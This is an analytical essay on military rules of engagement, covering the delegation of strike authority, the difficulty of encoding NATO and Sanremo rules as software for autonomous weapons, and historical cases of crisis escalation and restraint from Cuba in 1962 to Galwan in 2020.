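According to The Cipher Brief's summary, a partly declassified military study of the campaign from 2015 to 2017 concluded that delegating the authority to strike was not a major factor in the rise in civilian casualties. This counts against the claim that delegation necessarily increases civilian deaths. However, the study relied on confirmed casualties, and the official count was probably far too low. In April 2016 the military acknowledged 26 civilian deaths and injuries from more than 40,000 bombs, and a senior defense official told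 Military Times that the true toll was almost certainly higher.

Reserving approval for senior commanders does not guarantee that crews obey the limits. BuzzFeed News reports that a coalition strike at Hatra, in Iraq, broke a limit written in the orders as "NCV = 0".

### Changes since 2025

The second Trump administration has again moved authority to approve air strikes down to commanders. On 28 February 2025 Hegseth confirmed a policy that lets them carry out strikes without case-by-case approval from Washington, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Trump Admin Loosens Rules for US Military Airstrikes*. A defense official quoted in Air Force Times' *Trump administration eases restrictions on military airstrikes* (2025) said the target must already have an official terrorist designation. The official also said military leaders thought the Biden White House had been too involved in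 approving strikes and had slowed them down.

Under this policy, politicians still control who is on the list of designated groups, but they no longer review each attack, so they do not weigh the risk to bystanders each time. A person may not be able to approve shots as fast as a machine can find targets, so a commander would have to delegate to an autonomous weapon in much the same way, by setting the conditions beforehand.

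Delegation has gone further in other areas. Small Wars Journal's *Pentagon Expands U.S. Base Commanders’ Authority to Counter Drone Threats* (2026) reported in January that base commanders had gained more power to act against drones. On 2 March 2026, early in the American campaign against Iran, Hegseth repeated his promise to do without "stupid rules of engagement". He did not say which approvals he had removed, if any.

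A strike in the opening days of that campaign hit a girls' school in Minab, in southern Iran, and reportedly killed more than 150 people, most of them students. According to the Washington Examiner's *‘No stupid rules of engagement’ for US when it comes to war*, neither the United States nor Israel had yet taken responsibility, and Hegseth said the Pentagon was investigating. Whether looser rules played a part is unclear without knowing who fired and who approved the attack.

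Human Rights Watch's *US Defense Secretary’s Media Remarks on Rules of Engagement* (2026) also raised the concern that Hegseth had weakened the posts and procedures meant to keep American forces within the laws of war. These safeguards matter more when authority is delegated, because a commander who no longer has to ask Washington relies more on nearby lawyers and analysts.

In June 2026 Admiral Cooper, the head of Central Command, sent his commanders a memo on their duty to protect civilians. His spokesman told Breaking Defense that it was a "general reminder to the force", one of many (*In memo to CENTCOM commanders, Cooper warns of duty to protect civilians*, 2026). Such a reminder does not change which officers decide whether to strike.

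## Could software read NATO's numbered rules?

A commander who lets a machine choose targets has to set its limits in advance, and NATO already writes its rules of engagement in a form that seems suited to this. Planners pick numbered rules from a catalog called MC 362/1 and fill in the blanks for each mission. A computer could easily store these rules, but applying them is harder because many depend on words that officers interpret as events unfold.

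### What is public about MC 362/1

The catalog was still under development in October 1997, according to the reference list in a NATO peace-support concept (NATO, 1997). The Military Committee, the alliance's senior military body, issued MC 362/1 in June 2003. Lin (2014) gives a detailed public account in *The Development of NATO's Rules of Engagement*. Lin, a lieutenant colonel who taught at Taiwan's National Defense University, wrote it in Chinese.

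The rules run from series 10, on where the force's own units may go, to series 42, on attack. Series 15 covers warnings, series 23 target identification and series 38 mines. Annexes give guidance for air and naval operations. As in the model rules by Cole and colleagues, commanders may go beyond self-defense only where a rule authorizes it. Boddens Hosang, a Dutch defense ministry lawyer, writes in *Control Through ROE in Military Operations* (2021) that the blanks in the rules are marked DESIG, short for "designated".

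Approval rests with the North Atlantic Council, NATO's governing body, on which every member country sits. The Military Committee typically endorses its documents before they go to the Council, as it did with the *MC Concept for Counter-Terrorism* (2015). For a particular operation, operations and planning officers draft the rules alongside the plan, with advice from lawyers, and the alliance reviews and approves them. Lin reports that a country must notify the Council if it cannot accept a rule. The approved list alone therefore does not show what each country's forces may do.

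### How the Sanremo rules are built

The unclassified handbook by Cole and colleagues shows how a catalog of this kind works, but it is not NATO's text and its numbers mean different things. In NATO's catalog, series 23 covers identifying targets, while in the handbook it covers warning shots. A machine that received "23" without the catalog's name could therefore apply the wrong rule.

The handbook sorts its rules into fourteen groups by subject, such as self-defense or air operations. The groups contain 55 numbered series, each with lettered options. In series 23, option A prohibits warning shots, B permits them near stated elements, C permits them to enforce stated instructions and D permits them generally. The word SPECIFY marks a blank that the drafter must fill, for example with a place, weapon or nationality.

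Every set of rules must include a rule from each of series 10, 11 and 12 (defense of oneself, the unit and others), 60 (warnings) and 70 (carrying weapons), even if that rule is a prohibition. A mission beyond self-defense also needs a rule from series 20, and an armed conflict needs rules from series 30 (military objectives) and 32 (neutrals).

The remaining letters and numbers are spare, for rules the handbook does not list. In the model exchange over Bravo's territorial sea, the commander asked for rule 50F, which uses a spare letter. Rule 50D, which permits entry into a stated area for a stated purpose, would have given the same permission. Software could not rely on a fixed dictionary of these codes, because 50F could mean something else in the next operation.

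Four rules show how much the options differ in what they require of a machine:

- **30A** permits attacks on declared hostile forces and other military objectives inside a stated area. An added line lists who counts as declared hostile, which can include a country's armed forces, civilians taking a direct part in hostilities, and other named groups or vessels. A program can store the area and the country. It cannot store the civilians, because their conduct makes them targets.
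- **31C** governs how a crew must identify a target. The drafter chooses from thirteen means, among them sight, a transponder reply, thermal imaging and the track's origin and behavior, and states how many or which combination the crew needs.
- **57E** permits force, up to deadly force, against stated units that have entered a stated area and failed to leave when warned.
- **61E** permits harassment similar in extent and manner to harassment that any unit of the force has received. It has no blanks to fill, yet it leaves the most to judgment.

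To apply rule 61E, a program would need a record of every incident across the force and a way to compare the severity of different acts, such as cutting across a ship's bow and shining a laser at its bridge. If two opposing fleets used such programs, and each program rated the harassment its fleet received as slightly more severe than the harassment it gave, the harassment would escalate slightly with each exchange.

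### Two rules written as conditions

Suppose a naval force guards an oil platform. Its commander issues 57E for Bravo's patrol boats and a zone reaching two nautical miles from the platform. Under 31C, crews need any two of four means: a daylight camera, a thermal imager, data-link reports, and track origin and behavior. For a boat *x* at time *t*, a programmer might write:

```
identified(x)      =  at least k means m in M give reading(m, x) in U
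zone_breach(x, t)  =  inside(x, A, t) and t - warned_at(x) >= g
may_fire(x, t)     =  identified(x) and zone_breach(x, t) and lawful(x, t)
```

| Variable | Type | Source of the value |
|---|---|---|
| M, the accepted means | List | The order |
| k, how many must match | Whole number (here 2) | The order |
| U, the units covered | List of unit types | The order |
| A, the zone | Area on a chart | The order |
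| reading(m, x) | Unit type or "unknown" | A sensor or report, with some rate of error |
| inside(x, A, t) | True or false | A sensor, within its position error |
| warned_at(x) | Time | The ship's log for sending the warning; judgment for whether the boat's crew heard and understood it |
| g, time allowed to leave | Seconds | Missing from the rule, so the programmer must choose it |
| lawful(x, t) | True or false | Judgment |

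Suppose the programmer sets g at 120 seconds. A patrol boat crosses into the zone at noon, heading straight for the platform at 15 knots. The warship warns it by radio 30 seconds later. At 12:01:30 the boat turns around, and at the same speed it will be out of the zone by 12:03. The deadline passes at 12:02:30, when the boat is still about 230 meters inside. The zone test is then true even though the boat is obeying the warning.

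The programmer could add a condition that the boat must not be heading outward. That fixes this case, but a boat whose engine fails after the warning would still count as refusing to leave, and an attacker could turn away briefly to reset the test. An officer on the bridge who sees smoke or a crew waving can wait. The software needs another variable for each such case, and somebody has to think of it in advance.

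The identification test has a different gap. Under 31C, two matching means of identification are enough, and the text does not cover a third that contradicts them. If both cameras show a Bravo patrol boat and the data link reports an allied one, the test is still met. The cameras may also make the same mistake, since both see the same outline. A drafter could use a spare rule number to require two independent means and let a friendly report override any match.

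If may_fire correctly returns "true", the ship may fire but does not have to, because 57E only grants permission. Software that fired whenever the condition held would treat that permission as an order. The rule also sets the maximum force allowed but not how much to use within that limit. If a higher commander had retained the rule, the program would need another variable to record whether that commander had released it.

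The programmer chose the 120-second limit in this example, though it may determine whether a crew lives. If the Council approved the words and an engineer later supplied the number, nobody with authority over the rules would have chosen it. Boddens Hosang argues that the existing system of rules can handle autonomous weapons, but may eventually have to move from rules for operators to rules for particular weapons. A weapon-specific rule could state the time limit, so that the people who approve the rule also approve the number.

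### Where the catalog resists translation

The restrictive default looks easy to code. Prolog, a programming language built on logic, works in a similar way, because it treats anything it cannot prove from its stored facts and rules as false. But the handbook has several exceptions:

| Action | If no rule mentions it |
|---|---|
| Most uses of force to carry out a mission | Not allowed |
| Individual and unit self-defense | Allowed, unless a rule in groups 10 to 19 limits it |
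| Direct fire, and indirect fire that an observer can see land | Allowed, unless a rule restricts it |
| Indirect fire that nobody observes | Not allowed |
| Ordinary freedom of navigation and overflight | Allowed, unless a rule restricts it |

A program would therefore have to classify an action before it could select the default that applied, and countries define observed and unobserved fire differently. The defaults also change what a rule means. Rule 10B permits non-deadly force in individual self-defense. Since self-defense is already allowed, a program that applied the rules literally would treat 10B as adding nothing. Its drafters presumably meant it for countries that let commanders limit self-defense, where it would prohibit deadly force.

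The options within a series often contradict each other, as Cole and colleagues intended. Countries hold different legal views, so the handbook offers rules for all of them to choose from and does not seek consensus on each one. Software must therefore load only the rules that a commander has issued. It also can't rely on an option's letter to tell whether the rule permits or prohibits something. Option A is a prohibition in series 23 and a permission in series 30.

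One rule can also make another ineffective. Rule 102B permits air combat beyond visual range, but 31A requires visual identification, aided by nothing stronger than devices such as binoculars, so a pilot given both can rarely use the permission. Rule 57D permits force against units that enter a zone without permission, while 57E requires a warning. If a commander issues both, the warning no longer protects anyone, because 57D permits force without it. For a planned attack, the targeting cell needs a permission under series 20 as well as rule 30A. A programmer has to know that permissions add to one another, while requirements such as 31C apply to all of them, except perhaps in self-defense.

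The handbook's samples would mislead a machine. The sample order for enforcing sanctions leaves out the compulsory series 60 and 70, so under the restrictive default its sailors may use deadly force but have no authority to carry weapons. A chart comparing four countries' rules marks warning shots "YES" beside 23A, the rule that prohibits them. Human readers would understand what was meant in both cases, and a simple consistency checker would have caught both errors. The safest use for machine-readable rules is probably to help staff officers find such errors before an order goes out.

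Some of the words have no agreed meaning. The glossary does not define harassment, and a note tells drafters to add a definition if there is doubt. Other terms have several meanings. The handbook defines hostile intent as the threat of an imminent attack, but NATO uses the phrase more broadly, as in the lessons Lin describes from its school at Oberammergau, in Germany. In one scenario from Afghanistan, a group has built a bomb and is moving it by donkey to plant on a road that patrols often use. The bombers are not yet about to attack anyone, but this is taught as a case of hostile intent in which NATO's rule 42-1 permits an attack.

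The difference determines what authority a soldier needs to use force. A soldier facing an imminent attack can rely on self-defense, but needs rule 42-1 to be in force to attack the men with the donkey. Gaston (2017) found that policy or tactical restrictions often made the rules on hostile act and hostile intent unavailable in Afghanistan. A program that applied the handbook's definition to NATO's rules would miss some targets that 42-1 allows, and one that used NATO's definition for self-defense would fire too early.

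Part of the difficulty predates computers. In *Converting treaties into tactics on military operations*, Carswell, writing as a Red Cross delegate and former military lawyer, observed that the law of armed conflict does not translate easily into coherent rules even for human forces.

### Which steps of the targeting checklist are lookups?

For planned attacks, Cole and colleagues provide an eleven-step checklist that resembles a flowchart, with a yes-or-no answer at nearly every step. Only three of the steps require only checking a list or an order.

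| Step | Question | What it takes to answer |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Do the rules or orders authorize the attack? | Lookup |
| 2 | Is the target on a no-strike or restricted list? | Lookup |
| 3 | Does it contribute effectively to enemy military action? | Evaluation |
| 4 | Would destroying it now give a definite military advantage? | Evaluation |
| 5 | Is harm to civilians or their property expected? | Estimate |
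| 6 | Do the targeting directive and rules permit such harm? | Lookup |
| 7 | Would another target give the same advantage at less risk? | Evaluation |
| 8 | Have the attackers taken all feasible precautions? | Evaluation |
| 9 | Where circumstances permit, have civilians had an effective warning? | Log entry and evaluation |
| 10 | Would the expected harm be excessive compared with the advantage? | Evaluation |
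| 11 | Attack permitted, but keep monitoring | Repeated checking |

The lookups depend on accurate inputs. Step 2 catches a hospital if the list has the right coordinates and the attacker has identified the building correctly. Step 5 can use a calculation like the American collateral damage estimate, with the same weaknesses. If the answer at step 5 is no, the attacker skips to step 11, so if the estimate misses the people inside a building, the attacker also skips the tests of precaution and proportionality.

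A program that followed step 9 literally would give warning even of surprise attacks. A warning is required only where circumstances permit, but the step's instruction after a "no" is to issue one before going on. Step 11 requires the attacker to reassess if the situation changes, so a machine would have to keep running the tests until its weapon could no longer be stopped.

Commanders can replace some evaluations with simple checks by setting a stricter standard than the law. The handbook's examples include bans on attacks likely to cause collateral damage and on attacks expected to harm a stated number or class of people, such as children. A machine could compare an estimate of the harm with such a limit. It would refuse some lawful attacks, and the proportionality test would still apply, as it does with the American casualty cutoff.

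### Research on putting rules into logic or code

*Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, November 2026) proposes running rules of engagement directly as code. An armed force would register each autonomous system and tie it to a responsible legal person. A planner would write the mission plan in the usual format and pair paragraphs of the order with fixed rules, each stating a condition, what it permits or forbids, and what notice must be given. A component called a legal interlock would check the rules before the system acts. For some classes of engagement, the system could use force only if the separate interlocks of several designated officers all allowed it.

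The example is a fictional exercise in which a search-and-rescue drone flies through high mountains. A chip inside the drone applies four clauses and blocks any maneuver outside the plan, even without a radio link. Software at headquarters applies two others to the records that the drone sends back. If the link is down, an order canceling the mission takes effect only when the link returns, but the drone's authority still ends at limits set in the plan.

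The design deals well with limits of place, time and authority, which resemble the rows that the order supplies in the zone example. But a rescue drone does not have to decide whether a boat is hostile or whether harm to bystanders is excessive. Blycha and colleagues leave lethal autonomous weapons to a later paper and list empirical validation among their open questions, so the proposal is not yet evidence that coded rules of engagement work.

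Other researchers have tried to represent rules that hold by degrees. Deontic logic, the logic of duties and permissions, gives answers such as permitted, forbidden or obligatory. *Mechanical Conscience* (2026) adds a function that scores how far a system complies with each norm, and a controller can use that score continuously. *Fuzzy Representation of Norms* (2026), which concerns robots in everyday life, argues that true-or-false logic is too coarse for ethical rules and uses fuzzy logic, in which a statement can be partly true.

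Rule 61E is an obvious candidate for either method because it uses the phrase "similar extent". Software could score one ship's harassment as 0.8 times as severe as another's. That would not settle how to build the scale or whether 0.8 is similar enough, which a commander now decides case by case. Grading could do harm elsewhere, for example if a high identification score made up for a missing warning.

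*Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (2025) instead measures the military decisions of large language models against the law's targeting norms and the American casualty cutoff. Such tests can expose bad choices without a formula for proportionality. They cannot guarantee that a model's next choice will be sound, whereas a hard-coded boundary can guarantee the one thing it covers.

Road traffic rules are a closer comparison because they are also short, numbered and written for people. *Mind the Gaps* (2025) describes a system that translates the British Highway Code's junction rules (170 to 183) into Prolog and Logical English, a restricted form of English that a computer can process. The translation stays as close as possible to the original so that people and vehicles could work from the same text. Under Rule 171, drivers should wait for a "safe gap" before moving off, and the system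 needs extra rules to capture the common sense drivers use to judge one. "Failed to depart when warned" also needs extra rules, and an opponent may try to exploit whatever definition the programmer chooses.

Two older projects dealt with putting rules into formal logic. *Social, Legal, Ethical, Empathetic, and Cultural Rules* (2023) sets out a systematic way to translate rules written for people into classical logic, so that standard reasoning software can use them. *A Deontic Logic Analysis of Autonomous Systems' Safety* (2020) started with Intel's driving-safety proposal, which was already written as equations of motion meant to prevent accidents if every car obeyed them. It restated part of the proposal in a deontic logic so that engineers could reason about what the cars ought to do.

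Intel's task was easier in one respect, because sensors can measure a car's distance and speed. A military zone rule could use the same approach for the boundary, the time limit and the boat's heading, if its drafters agreed on the numbers. The equations would not help determine whose boat it is or why it has not left.

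## Do rules of engagement keep crises from escalating?

Governments have long used rules of engagement to stop a clash between a few ships or planes from becoming a war. During the Korean War, Washington restricted the routes General Douglas MacArthur's aircraft could fly, to keep them out of Chinese airspace, and gave pilots "Intercept and Engagement Instructions". Staff officers began calling these rules of engagement, and the Joint Chiefs of Staff informally adopted the term in 1958, according to Reilly's *The Rules of Engagement in the Conduct of Special Operations* (1996). In the Cold War, the rules at sea implied that an American captain should take the first hit from a Soviet ship, because firing too early might start a nuclear war. The US Army's legal chapter, *Rules of Engagement*, still lists avoiding unwanted escalation as one of the rules' purposes. American forces should not,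 for example, push a potential opponent into firing in self-defense.

### Too tight or too loose

The political scientist Scott Sagan described two ways the rules can fail in his 1991 *Security Studies* article *Rules of Engagement*. If the rules are too tight, forces hold fire when they should not, and lose people or fail in their mission. If the rules are too loose, forces use more violence than their leaders want and provoke the other side. Loosening a rule protects the force but makes provocation more likely, so leaders have to choose which error they would rather risk.

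Suppose a captain thinks there is a probability *p* that an approaching plane is about to attack. Let *L* be the harm from holding fire if the plane is attacking, and *E* the harm from firing if it is not. Firing has the lower expected harm when *p* × *L* is greater than (1 − *p*) × *E*, which means when *p* is above *E* / (*E* + *L*). If a mistaken shot would do nine times as much harm as a mistaken delay, the captain should be more than 90 percent sure before firing. When a mistaken shot could lead to nuclear war, the captain should be almost certain. Once a war has begun, a mistaken shot can do less to escalate the conflict, so the threshold falls.

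The calculation treats the captain's knowledge as fixed. A radio warning, a better sensor or another five miles of distance can reduce both errors at once, so rules that give a captain more time may help more than rules that only move the threshold.

Reilly, a US Navy officer, objected that Sagan put the fault at the policy level, although staffs further down write the rules that troops follow. When American F-111F bombers attacked Libya in 1986, crews could drop bombs only if their bombing, navigation, radar and targeting systems were all working. Several writers blamed President Reagan for this restriction. W. Hays Parks, the legal adviser for the strikes, told Reilly that the American air commander in Europe had added it and that neither Reagan nor the defense secretary knew about it. The rules that crews follow can therefore reflect a different balance of risks from the one the president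 chose.

Rules of engagement can affect a crisis in three ways. They restrain a government's own forces. If an adversary knows the rules, they also signal which actions will draw fire. And they can give leaders more time by requiring a warning or a call to headquarters before anyone shoots. A rule that restrains forces well may still be a poor signal, so the three functions are worth considering separately.

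### Buying time off Cuba

In October 1962 President Kennedy ordered a naval blockade, which he called a quarantine, to stop the Soviet Union from shipping more missiles to Cuba. The Maritime Executive's *Defusing the Cuban Missile Crisis* notes that Kennedy had been reading *The Guns of August*, Barbara Tuchman's history of how European governments went to war in 1914.

Kennedy published the basic rule in the White House's *Interdiction of the Delivery of Offensive Weapons to Cuba* (1962). Ships could use force only in self-defense or if a vessel refused directions after reasonable efforts to communicate them, and then only as much as necessary. The Joint Chiefs had sent commanders the detailed rules twelve hours before Kennedy announced the quarantine on television, according to the Naval History and Heritage Command. A captain was to signal a ship to stop, then fire across its bow, and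 only then fire to disable it.

The U.S. Naval Institute's *To the Brink of Armageddon* describes the 1962 quarantine of Cuba, in which twelve destroyers were spread along an arc with the carrier Essex and five more destroyers behind them. Kennedy and his defense secretary, Robert McNamara, directed the operation through the Joint Chiefs and made some decisions ship by ship. They let the Soviet tanker Bucharest through because it was plainly not carrying missiles. The first vessel the Navy boarded was the Marucla, a Lebanese freighter under Soviet charter, and boarding it was less of an affront to Moscow than boarding a Soviet ship would have been. By then, the slow procedure had given the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, time to order the Soviet ships carrying weapons to stop or turn back, and they had done so.

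The rules worked less well away from the surface line. Declassified notes published by the National Security Archive (2012) show Pentagon officials trying to keep military operations from accidentally starting a clash. Washington told Moscow that American ships would order a submarine to surface by dropping four or five small explosive charges and sending a coded sonar signal. Soviet submarine officers later said that the message never reached them. On 27 October American ships, whose crews thought the Soviets knew this procedure, dropped such charges around the submarine B-59, which carried a nuclear torpedo. One officer aboard recalled that the captain, thinking war might have begun, ordered the torpedo made ready before others calmed him. Historians dispute parts of that account, but the signal clearly failed.

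On 27 October 1962, a Soviet missile battery in Cuba shot down an American U-2 spy plane and killed its pilot. Soviet commanders on the island had approved the shot without asking Moscow. Kennedy's advisers had agreed four days earlier that the United States would respond to such an attack by bombing the missile site responsible. Kennedy decided to wait, and Khrushchev agreed the next day to withdraw the missiles. A machine programmed to carry out the agreed response automatically would have bombed the site.

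Washington and Moscow set up a direct teletype link in 1963, so that leaders could reach each other faster in the next crisis.

### Loosening the rules after an attack

On 17 May 1987 an Iraqi jet fired two Exocet missiles at the frigate USS Stark in the Persian Gulf and killed 37 sailors. Iraq was at war with Iran, and its planes often attacked ships trading with Iran, but the United States did not consider Iraq an enemy. The Stark's crew tracked the jet for many miles, warned it only shortly before the missiles hit, and never fired.

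The Navy's investigation found that the rules were not too tight. They already allowed the Stark to warn the jet and then defend itself against hostile intent without taking the first hit. The captain and his officers had not believed that an Iraqi plane would attack them, and the Navy relieved the captain of command. *Naval Rules of Engagement* (Hayes, 1989), a study by a naval officer, similarly concluded that commanders' perceptions affect when they use the rules as much as the other side's actions do.

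The Pentagon revised the rules anyway. The U.S. Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988) reports that the new guidance clarified commanders' authority to act on hostile intent and stressed that they did not have to wait to be shot at. In September 1987 the government also reissued a public notice asking pilots in the region to be ready to identify themselves and state their intentions, and warning that an aircraft that ignored a challenge or flew in a threatening way might be at risk. By the Pentagon's account, pilots generally accepted the notice, with some grumbling, but few airlines changed their routes.

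Fourteen months after the attack on the Stark, the cruiser USS Vincennes, operating under the revised rules, shot down an Iranian airliner and killed all 290 people aboard. The revision had put more weight on protecting ships from attacks like the one on the Stark. If the old rules were already loose enough for ships to defend themselves, as the Navy found, better training and earlier warnings might have protected ships with less risk to other aircraft. Parks wrote in the U.S. Naval Institute's magazine in 1989 that frustration, confusion and distrust over rules of engagement had been building among military operators since Vietnam.

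In an earlier example, from the Vietnam War, leaders loosened the rules after an attack. On 2 August 1964 three North Vietnamese torpedo boats approached the destroyer USS Maddox in the Gulf of Tonkin. Its crew fired three warning shots and, three minutes later, opened fire at 9,000 yards. The boats fired torpedoes and missed. President Johnson played down the incident because his advisers thought a local commander might have acted alone. According to *Use of Naval Force in Crises* (Bouchard, 1988), Johnson then quickly approved an order sending the Maddox back with a second destroyer, on the advice of the lieutenant commander who had drafted it.

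Under the new instructions, the ships patrolled farther from the coast but were to treat North Vietnamese forces as belligerents from first detection. Two nights later the crews reported another attack and fired at radar contacts for hours. The second attack almost certainly never happened. Johnson ordered air strikes on North Vietnam in response, and Congress passed the resolution that he used to widen the war. The looser instructions made it more likely that a nervous crew would shoot at a doubtful contact when Washington was ready to retaliate. But they did not oblige Johnson to bomb, and his government had drawn up target lists months earlier.

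South Korea also loosened its rules after North Korea shelled Yeonpyeong, an island near the disputed sea boundary, on 23 November 2010, killing two marines and two civilians. The rules at the time called for a proportionate response with similar weapons, to keep any exchange small. The marines took about 13 minutes to fire back and fired roughly 80 shells to North Korea's 170 or so. South Korean jets were in the air but did not strike.

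Many South Koreans thought the response was weak, and the defense minister resigned. His successor, Kim Kwan-jin, told parliament that jets would bomb the North if it attacked again. The new guidance set different rules for attacks on civilians and based the size of a response on the harm done instead of the number and type of shells. Under this guidance, local commanders were to act first and report afterward.

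The change was partly a signal to the North, and it left leaders less time to think. But South Korean commanders did not use all the freedom they had gained. When North Korea fired across the land border in August 2015, they waited about an hour before firing dozens of shells in reply, and the two governments negotiated an end to the confrontation within days. In 2010, American pressure had helped restrain the South alongside the written rule. Robert Gates, then the American defense secretary, wrote in his memoir *Duty* that the South's first plans for retaliation were "disproportionately aggressive" and that American officials spent days on the telephone trying to calm things down.

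### Rules announced in public

Governments have a good reason to tell an opponent what will draw fire. *Escalation Management in the Early Stages of International Crisis* (Beardsley, Wilkenfeld and colleagues, 2024) describes the early stages of a crisis as volatile because each side is unsure of the other's red lines. But Turkey's experience shows that a public rule can go wrong.

Syria shot down a Turkish reconnaissance jet in June 2012, killing both crew members. Four days later Prime Minister Recep Tayyip Erdogan announced in parliament that Turkey had changed its rules of engagement and would treat as a target any military element that approached the border from Syria and posed a danger. The Turkish air force shot down a Syrian helicopter in 2013 and a Syrian jet in 2014. Both times Syria protested but did not retaliate, so the rule seemed to carry little risk.

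In September 2015 Russia began bombing Syrian rebels, and its planes soon crossed into Turkish airspace. Turkish leaders warned that their rules of engagement applied to everyone. On 24 November a Turkish F-16 shot down a Russian Su-24 bomber. Turkey told the United Nations that the bomber had been in its airspace for 17 seconds and had ignored ten warnings in five minutes. Russia denied that the plane had crossed the border, and the surviving crew member said he had heard no warning. Fire from the ground killed the pilot as he parachuted down, and a Russian marine died in the rescue.

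Turkey's rule treated an aircraft's approach from Syria as a sign of danger, which made sense when the aircraft were Syrian. But the rule also covered aircraft from Russia, a nuclear power that was flying along the border for other reasons and had no dispute with Turkey that required a fight. Erdogan said two days after the shootdown that Turkey might have acted differently if it had known the plane was Russian. If so, the rule was broader than the policy behind it. A rule triggered by a 17-second crossing also leaves no time to consult anyone about what a shot might lead to.

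It is unclear who made the decision. Prime Minister Ahmet Davutoglu said he had given the order himself, but after the 2016 coup attempt Turkish officials blamed the pilots and detained them.

Russia then announced its own rules. Fighters would escort its bombers, and its forces would destroy any target that threatened them. It also sent long-range S-400 missiles to its base in Syria and imposed economic sanctions on Turkey. Turkish jets largely stayed out of Syrian airspace until the following summer, after Erdogan had sent Moscow a letter of regret. The Russian announcement seems to have worked better as a signal than the Turkish one, but Russia also had much more force behind it.

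India used the same method in 2025, after gunmen killed 26 people at Pahalgam, in Indian-controlled Kashmir, and India blamed Pakistan. On 29 April officials told the press that Prime Minister Narendra Modi had given the armed forces "complete operational freedom" to choose the method, targets and timing of a response. Within hours Pakistan's information minister said his government expected an Indian strike in the next 24 to 36 hours. India struck on 7 May and immediately announced that it had hit no Pakistani military sites and did not want to escalate.

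The orders may have been much tighter than Modi's promise. Pakistan shot down Indian jets that first night; India later admitted losses but gave no number. In June Captain Shiv Kumar, India's defense attaché in Indonesia, told a seminar in Jakarta that India lost aircraft because political leaders had barred attacks on Pakistan's military sites and air defenses. The Indian embassy said the press had taken his remarks out of context. But the head of the air force, A. P. Singh, said in August that the government had imposed no restrictions.

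If Kumar was right, India's rules on the first night were too tight, a kind of failure Sagan described, and India accepted this in the hope that Pakistan would let the matter end there. Pakistan did not, and India went on to attack air defenses and then air bases, while Pakistan struck Indian bases, before a ceasefire on 10 May. Anyone who took "complete operational freedom" as a description of the rules would have misjudged what Indian pilots were allowed to do on 7 May. The phrase was probably aimed as much at Indian voters as at Pakistan.

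### A limit that both sides accepted

In most of these cases, one government wrote the rule and its opponent had to guess at it. India and China instead agreed on a rule in 1996, when they signed an agreement on military confidence-building along the Line of Actual Control, the disputed boundary between them. Neither side may open fire within two kilometers of the line, and soldiers who come face to face must show restraint and avoid escalation. Soldiers may carry guns there, although people often call the agreement a ban on firearms.

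By the agreement's own terms, some of its provisions depend on the two countries agreeing where the line runs, which they have never done. On the night of 15 June 2020, Indian and Chinese troops fought in the Galwan valley with stones, iron rods and clubs studded with nails. Twenty Indian soldiers died, some after falling into the freezing river. China later acknowledged four deaths on its side. These were the first deaths in fighting on that border in 45 years.

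Opposition politicians in India asked why the government had sent soldiers into danger unarmed. The foreign minister, S. Jaishankar, answered that the men were armed but had followed the long-standing practice of not using their weapons in face-offs. According to Indian press reports, the government then allowed commanders to authorize firearms in extraordinary circumstances. In September each side accused the other of firing warning shots near Pangong lake. Nobody was hit, and three days later the two foreign ministers agreed that their troops should disengage, though the standoff went on for years.

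The ban did not prevent deaths, and soldiers had found ways to hurt each other that it did not cover. It also left the Indian soldiers more exposed than a looser rule would have. But it kept rifles and artillery out of a fight between two nuclear powers long enough for their generals to start talking.

### Restraint leaves few records

It is hard to judge from cases like these how often rules of engagement prevent escalation. Investigators wrote long reports on the Stark and the Vincennes, but a captain who holds fire and watches the plane turn away is rarely the subject of one. Historians know about the quiet decisions off Cuba because the crisis was so famous that governments opened their files. The rules in most other crises are still secret.

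When a crisis does not escalate, the rules of engagement may not be the reason. CNAS (2024) argues that truly inadvertent wars are rare because leaders usually pull back, as Kennedy did in 1962. If leaders are that cautious, a crisis might stay small under almost any rules. The absence of another attack like the one on Yeonpyeong also does not prove that South Korea's tougher guidance deterred one, since North Korea may not have wanted to repeat it.

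Bouchard tried to get around this by asking the same questions about each crisis, including whether leaders lost control of forces on the scene and, if so, what stopped the violence from spreading. He listed seven ways leaders can lose control, including broken communications, ambiguous orders and a fight that moves too fast. Poor standing guidance, such as badly written rules of engagement, is only one of the seven, so better rules could not have prevented every loss of control.

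Galwan is good and unusually direct evidence that the agreement restrained the soldiers it was meant to restrain. They had guns and a strong reason to use them, but they fought for hours and, by both governments' accounts, nobody fired. The case does not show whether a few shots that night would have led to a war.

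## How do states act just below another state's threshold for firing?

At Galwan, Indian and Chinese soldiers fought with clubs and stones under an agreement that forbade gunfire. When both sides know a threshold, it deters actions that would cross it but also shows which lesser actions are safe. Governments often exploit this through gray-zone action, coercion kept below the level they expect the other side to answer with force.

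### The logic of small steps

During the Cold War, Thomas Schelling, an American economist who shaped the theory of deterrence, described how an intruder can stay below a defender's threshold. The intruder begins "on a scale too small to provoke a reaction" and then takes slightly more each time, so that no single step triggers the response the defender has promised (quoted in Maass 2021, *Salami Tactics*).

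The method works because few people believe a threat to start a war over something small. Schelling wrote in *The Art of Commitment* that many territories are not worth a war, especially one that might get out of hand. The lecture notes *Credible Commitments* describe how Moscow could have taken West Berlin this way. Soviet troops move up after border clashes, and the communist side cuts the road to the city. The East Germans then offer to supply it, while Soviet tanks keep everyone else out. At each step Western governments have to decide whether this is an invasion, and they lose the city before they reach an answer.

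An intruder that knows exactly where a rival will fire can safely go closer than one that has to guess. Suppose a state gains one unit for every mile its plane gets closer to a rival's coast, and loses 20 units if the rival shoots the plane down. If the state knows that the rival fires at 12 miles and no sooner, it can fly the plane to just outside 12 miles. Now suppose the state knows only that the line is somewhere between 12 and 22 miles, with every point equally likely. Each mile inside 22 adds 10 percentage points to the chance of losing the plane, an average loss of 2 units for a gain of 1. The state does best to keep the plane outside 22 miles, so the rival's secrecy keeps it ten miles farther away.

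### Water cannon and fishing boats

China's coast guard carries out much of the country's activity below the threshold for firing in the South China Sea, using water cannon, blocking and ramming instead of guns. Militia crews in fishing boats add to the number of vessels. In March 2021 the Philippine government counted about 220 Chinese vessels at Whitsun Reef, and China replied that they were fishing boats sheltering from bad weather. Rules written for encounters with warships give a captain little guidance on how to respond to a large group of trawlers.

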